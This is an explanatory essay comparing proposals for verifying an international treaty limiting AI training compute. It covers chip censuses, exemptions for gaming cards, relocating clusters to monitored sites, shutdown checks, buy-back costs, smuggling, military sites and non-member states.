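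### How much would the census miss?

Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily. A small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. Aarne and Petrie accept that perfect coverage would be difficult, partly because governments could get companies to falsify their records. They still think the computing power the census missed would be comparable to that from other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

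Koopmanschap and Barten provide a rough check on this claim. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had not traced to a named company, they think outsiders could probably trace all but about a million. This is a judgement based on public data, and a census with legal powers should trace more. But a million H100-equivalents in one place would be enough to break even the loosest proposed limit.

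The lower the treaty's limit, the more complete a census has to be. Breaking a limit of 10^27 operations within a year takes about 79,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. To rule that out from records alone, the census would have to account for 99.6% of the stock. For a limit of 10^24, which 1,000 H100s could break in a month, it would have to account for 99.995%.

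These percentages assume the worst case, in which one violator has all the missing chips. If the missing chips were scattered among thousands of small companies and scrapyards, much lower coverage would be enough. The comparison with consumer chips leaves out how concentrated the missing chips might be. Gaming cards are spread across millions of homes, and a violator would have to collect and connect thousands of them. Missing data-centre chips may already be in one building, in servers designed to work together. Aarne and Petrie are probably right about the total, but a census cannot show how the chips it missed are distributed.

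### Gaming cards and small clusters

Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer GPUs from the regime because large companies do not use them at scale, for legal and practical reasons, and anyone who tried to buy a significant share of the world's supply would attract attention. They acknowledge that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre GPUs, and may even be better value. If necessary, a verifier could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

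Recalling the gaming graphics cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so restricting new ones would do little to stop someone who wanted a small amount of computing power. Aarne and Petrie suggest at most a small tax on features such as high-speed networking, which are useful in a cluster but not to most gamers.

Scher and colleagues exempt chips by quantity instead of type. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites covers any hardware that someone could use effectively for AI, so it would exempt a household with a few old games consoles but not a warehouse full of gaming cards. They also limit the chips' total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make illicit training across many small sites harder.

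An owner could not legally avoid this limit by splitting up a cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would therefore count as one cluster of about 1,000 if they trained a model together. This rule would be hard to enforce, because Scher and colleagues say that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret data centres.

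### Moving chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of every cluster above their limit, because they don't think a register and occasional inspections are enough. Initially, the monitoring would involve inspectors with physical access to the chips. Each cluster would have to be in a facility its government had declared to the treaty organisation. They consider this the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the world's stock of AI chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, theirs is the only one that includes moving chips into monitored facilities.

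Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with added monitoring and security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome because cloud customers already work this way. The change would be bigger for a hospital or bank that bought its own servers to keep its data on the premises.

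The host sites would also need spare capacity, since a thousand H100s draw about a megawatt. Scher and colleagues accept that some sites might have to build more first. They suggest the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid fair compensation.

Each government would submit a register of its clusters, with the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty organisation had certified its destruction, so an owner could not claim that missing chips had simply failed. Scher and colleagues compare the register to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members supplied inventories of their largest warships.

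They would start with the largest clusters, which can break the limit fastest. The times in the table assume that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
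| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 4 months to 2 years |

Each deadline roughly matches the time that the smallest cluster in its group would need to break the limit, so larger clusters in the group could break it much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100s would need only 1.3 days, but the authorities would have ten days to start monitoring it. Owners would have to report their clusters from the first day, but this would help only with honest owners.

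The timetable also conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives governments 120 days to find, list and move every cluster above the limit. The timetable's two years look more realistic for the smallest of these clusters.

### Switching off what inspectors cannot check

Scher and colleagues would require the owner of a monitored cluster to switch it off if inspectors could not tell whether it was doing forbidden work. Inspectors or other approved methods would then continually confirm that it stayed off. The shutdown could be temporary, since Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting would take only one to two years if the authorities were already tracking the chips.

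Whether a chip is powered off is easier to verify than almost anything else about it. When 10,000 H100s shut down, the site's electricity use falls by about 10 megawatts, regardless of who made the chips or what firmware they have. Cameras and inspectors could confirm that nobody had connected another power supply or removed the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

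However, the operator could restore power from that point. A large cluster could then break the 10^24 limit within days, so other states would have to respond almost immediately. Inspectors could slow a restart by storing the cluster's network switches elsewhere.

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, switching off a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost its owner about $160 million a year, after subtracting the savings on electricity. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to accept intrusive monitoring if it let them keep their chips running.

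### What would it cost to buy back a million H100s?

A government could also buy old chips and destroy them. Two sources give a rough range for the price of a used H100, which depends on its age and the market. If prices fall 30% a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a $25,000 H100 would sell for about $8,600 after three years. Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure for 16 H100s works out at about $31,000 each, probably closer to the price of new ones.

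| Price of an H100 | Cost of a million | Share of yearly investment in AI chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| $8,600 (three years old) | $8.6 billion | 0.9% |
| $12,300 (two years old) | $12.3 billion | 1.2% |
| $31,000 (2025 price) | $31 billion | 3.1% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that the world was investing close to $1 trillion a year. Even at the highest price, a million H100s would cost about as much as the industry spent in 11 days.

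The lowest price is probably too low for 2026. It equals only about half a year's rental income after electricity costs, so an owner with steady customers would be unlikely to sell. A large buy-back would also push prices up, especially if the agreement had limited the production of new chips.

A buy-back has two problems that matter more than its cost. In the last quarter of 2025, manufacturers were selling a million H100-equivalents about every three weeks, so a buy-back would achieve little unless new chips were already under control. A voluntary scheme would also mostly attract owners who were willing to obey the agreement anyway, because a state that wanted a secret cluster would not sell it for $31 billion.

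Buy-backs may be more useful for small clusters that inspectors would struggle to find. Scher and colleagues rate purchase and storage schemes as very useful for collecting clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents within a country, but only somewhat useful for reassuring other states. They also propose that governments buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody can repair them for a secret cluster.

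Inspectors would need to confirm that they were destroying the right chips. A seller might copy the serial number of a working H100 onto a scrapped one and hand over the scrapped one instead. Attestation could confirm the identity of a working H100, but inspectors would have to examine a dead chip, or an A100 card without attestation, more closely.

### Smuggled chips and makers that refuse to help

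Nvidia's records could show who first bought a smuggled chip, but not who has it now. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. To find smuggled chips, they suggest watching repair shops and informal dealers, rewarding people who hand chips in, and having undercover officers pose as buyers or sellers. Each country would have to keep its undercover work within its own borders, because a sting operation abroad would violate the other country's sovereignty.

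If China joined the treaty, American prosecutors could use the serial numbers in the register to find the people who supplied its smuggled chips. Holders might be more willing to declare these chips if the treaty barred governments from using the register in smuggling cases.

A maker that refuses to help causes a similar gap in the census. If Huawei withheld its sales records, verifiers would have only outside estimates of its production, which differ more than threefold for 2025. They could instead examine its suppliers, particularly those of high-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips use and which two or three companies dominate. The Chinese government could order Huawei to release its records, but the United States might suspect that they were false. Once inspectors have found the chips, they can be relocated or powered off without Huawei's help.

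### Military systems

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use clusters above the limit for work unrelated to AI, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. They admit that other members might consider this unfair.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a partial precedent for monitoring a site from outside. It let inspectors stationed outside former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. Inspectors at the edge of a military data centre could similarly measure its power use, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough without cameras, inspectors or monitoring hardware inside. Under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, even 1,000 H100s completely exempt from monitoring would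 be too many.

The draft treaty also provides for inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. But its executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own military bases. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was at the site.

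### States outside the agreement

A state that stays outside the agreement has no duty to declare its chips. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members would normally deny it new AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and might also stop it from renting chips in member states. A government that joined could keep using its chips under supervision and buy more. These restrictions would give many countries a good reason to join, but they would take years to weaken a country that already had a large stock of chips.

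If such a state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the response to Iran's nuclear programme, which included sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly would make it a stronger deterrent. But the threat would be much less credible against a nuclear-armed state, and carrying it out could start a far larger war.
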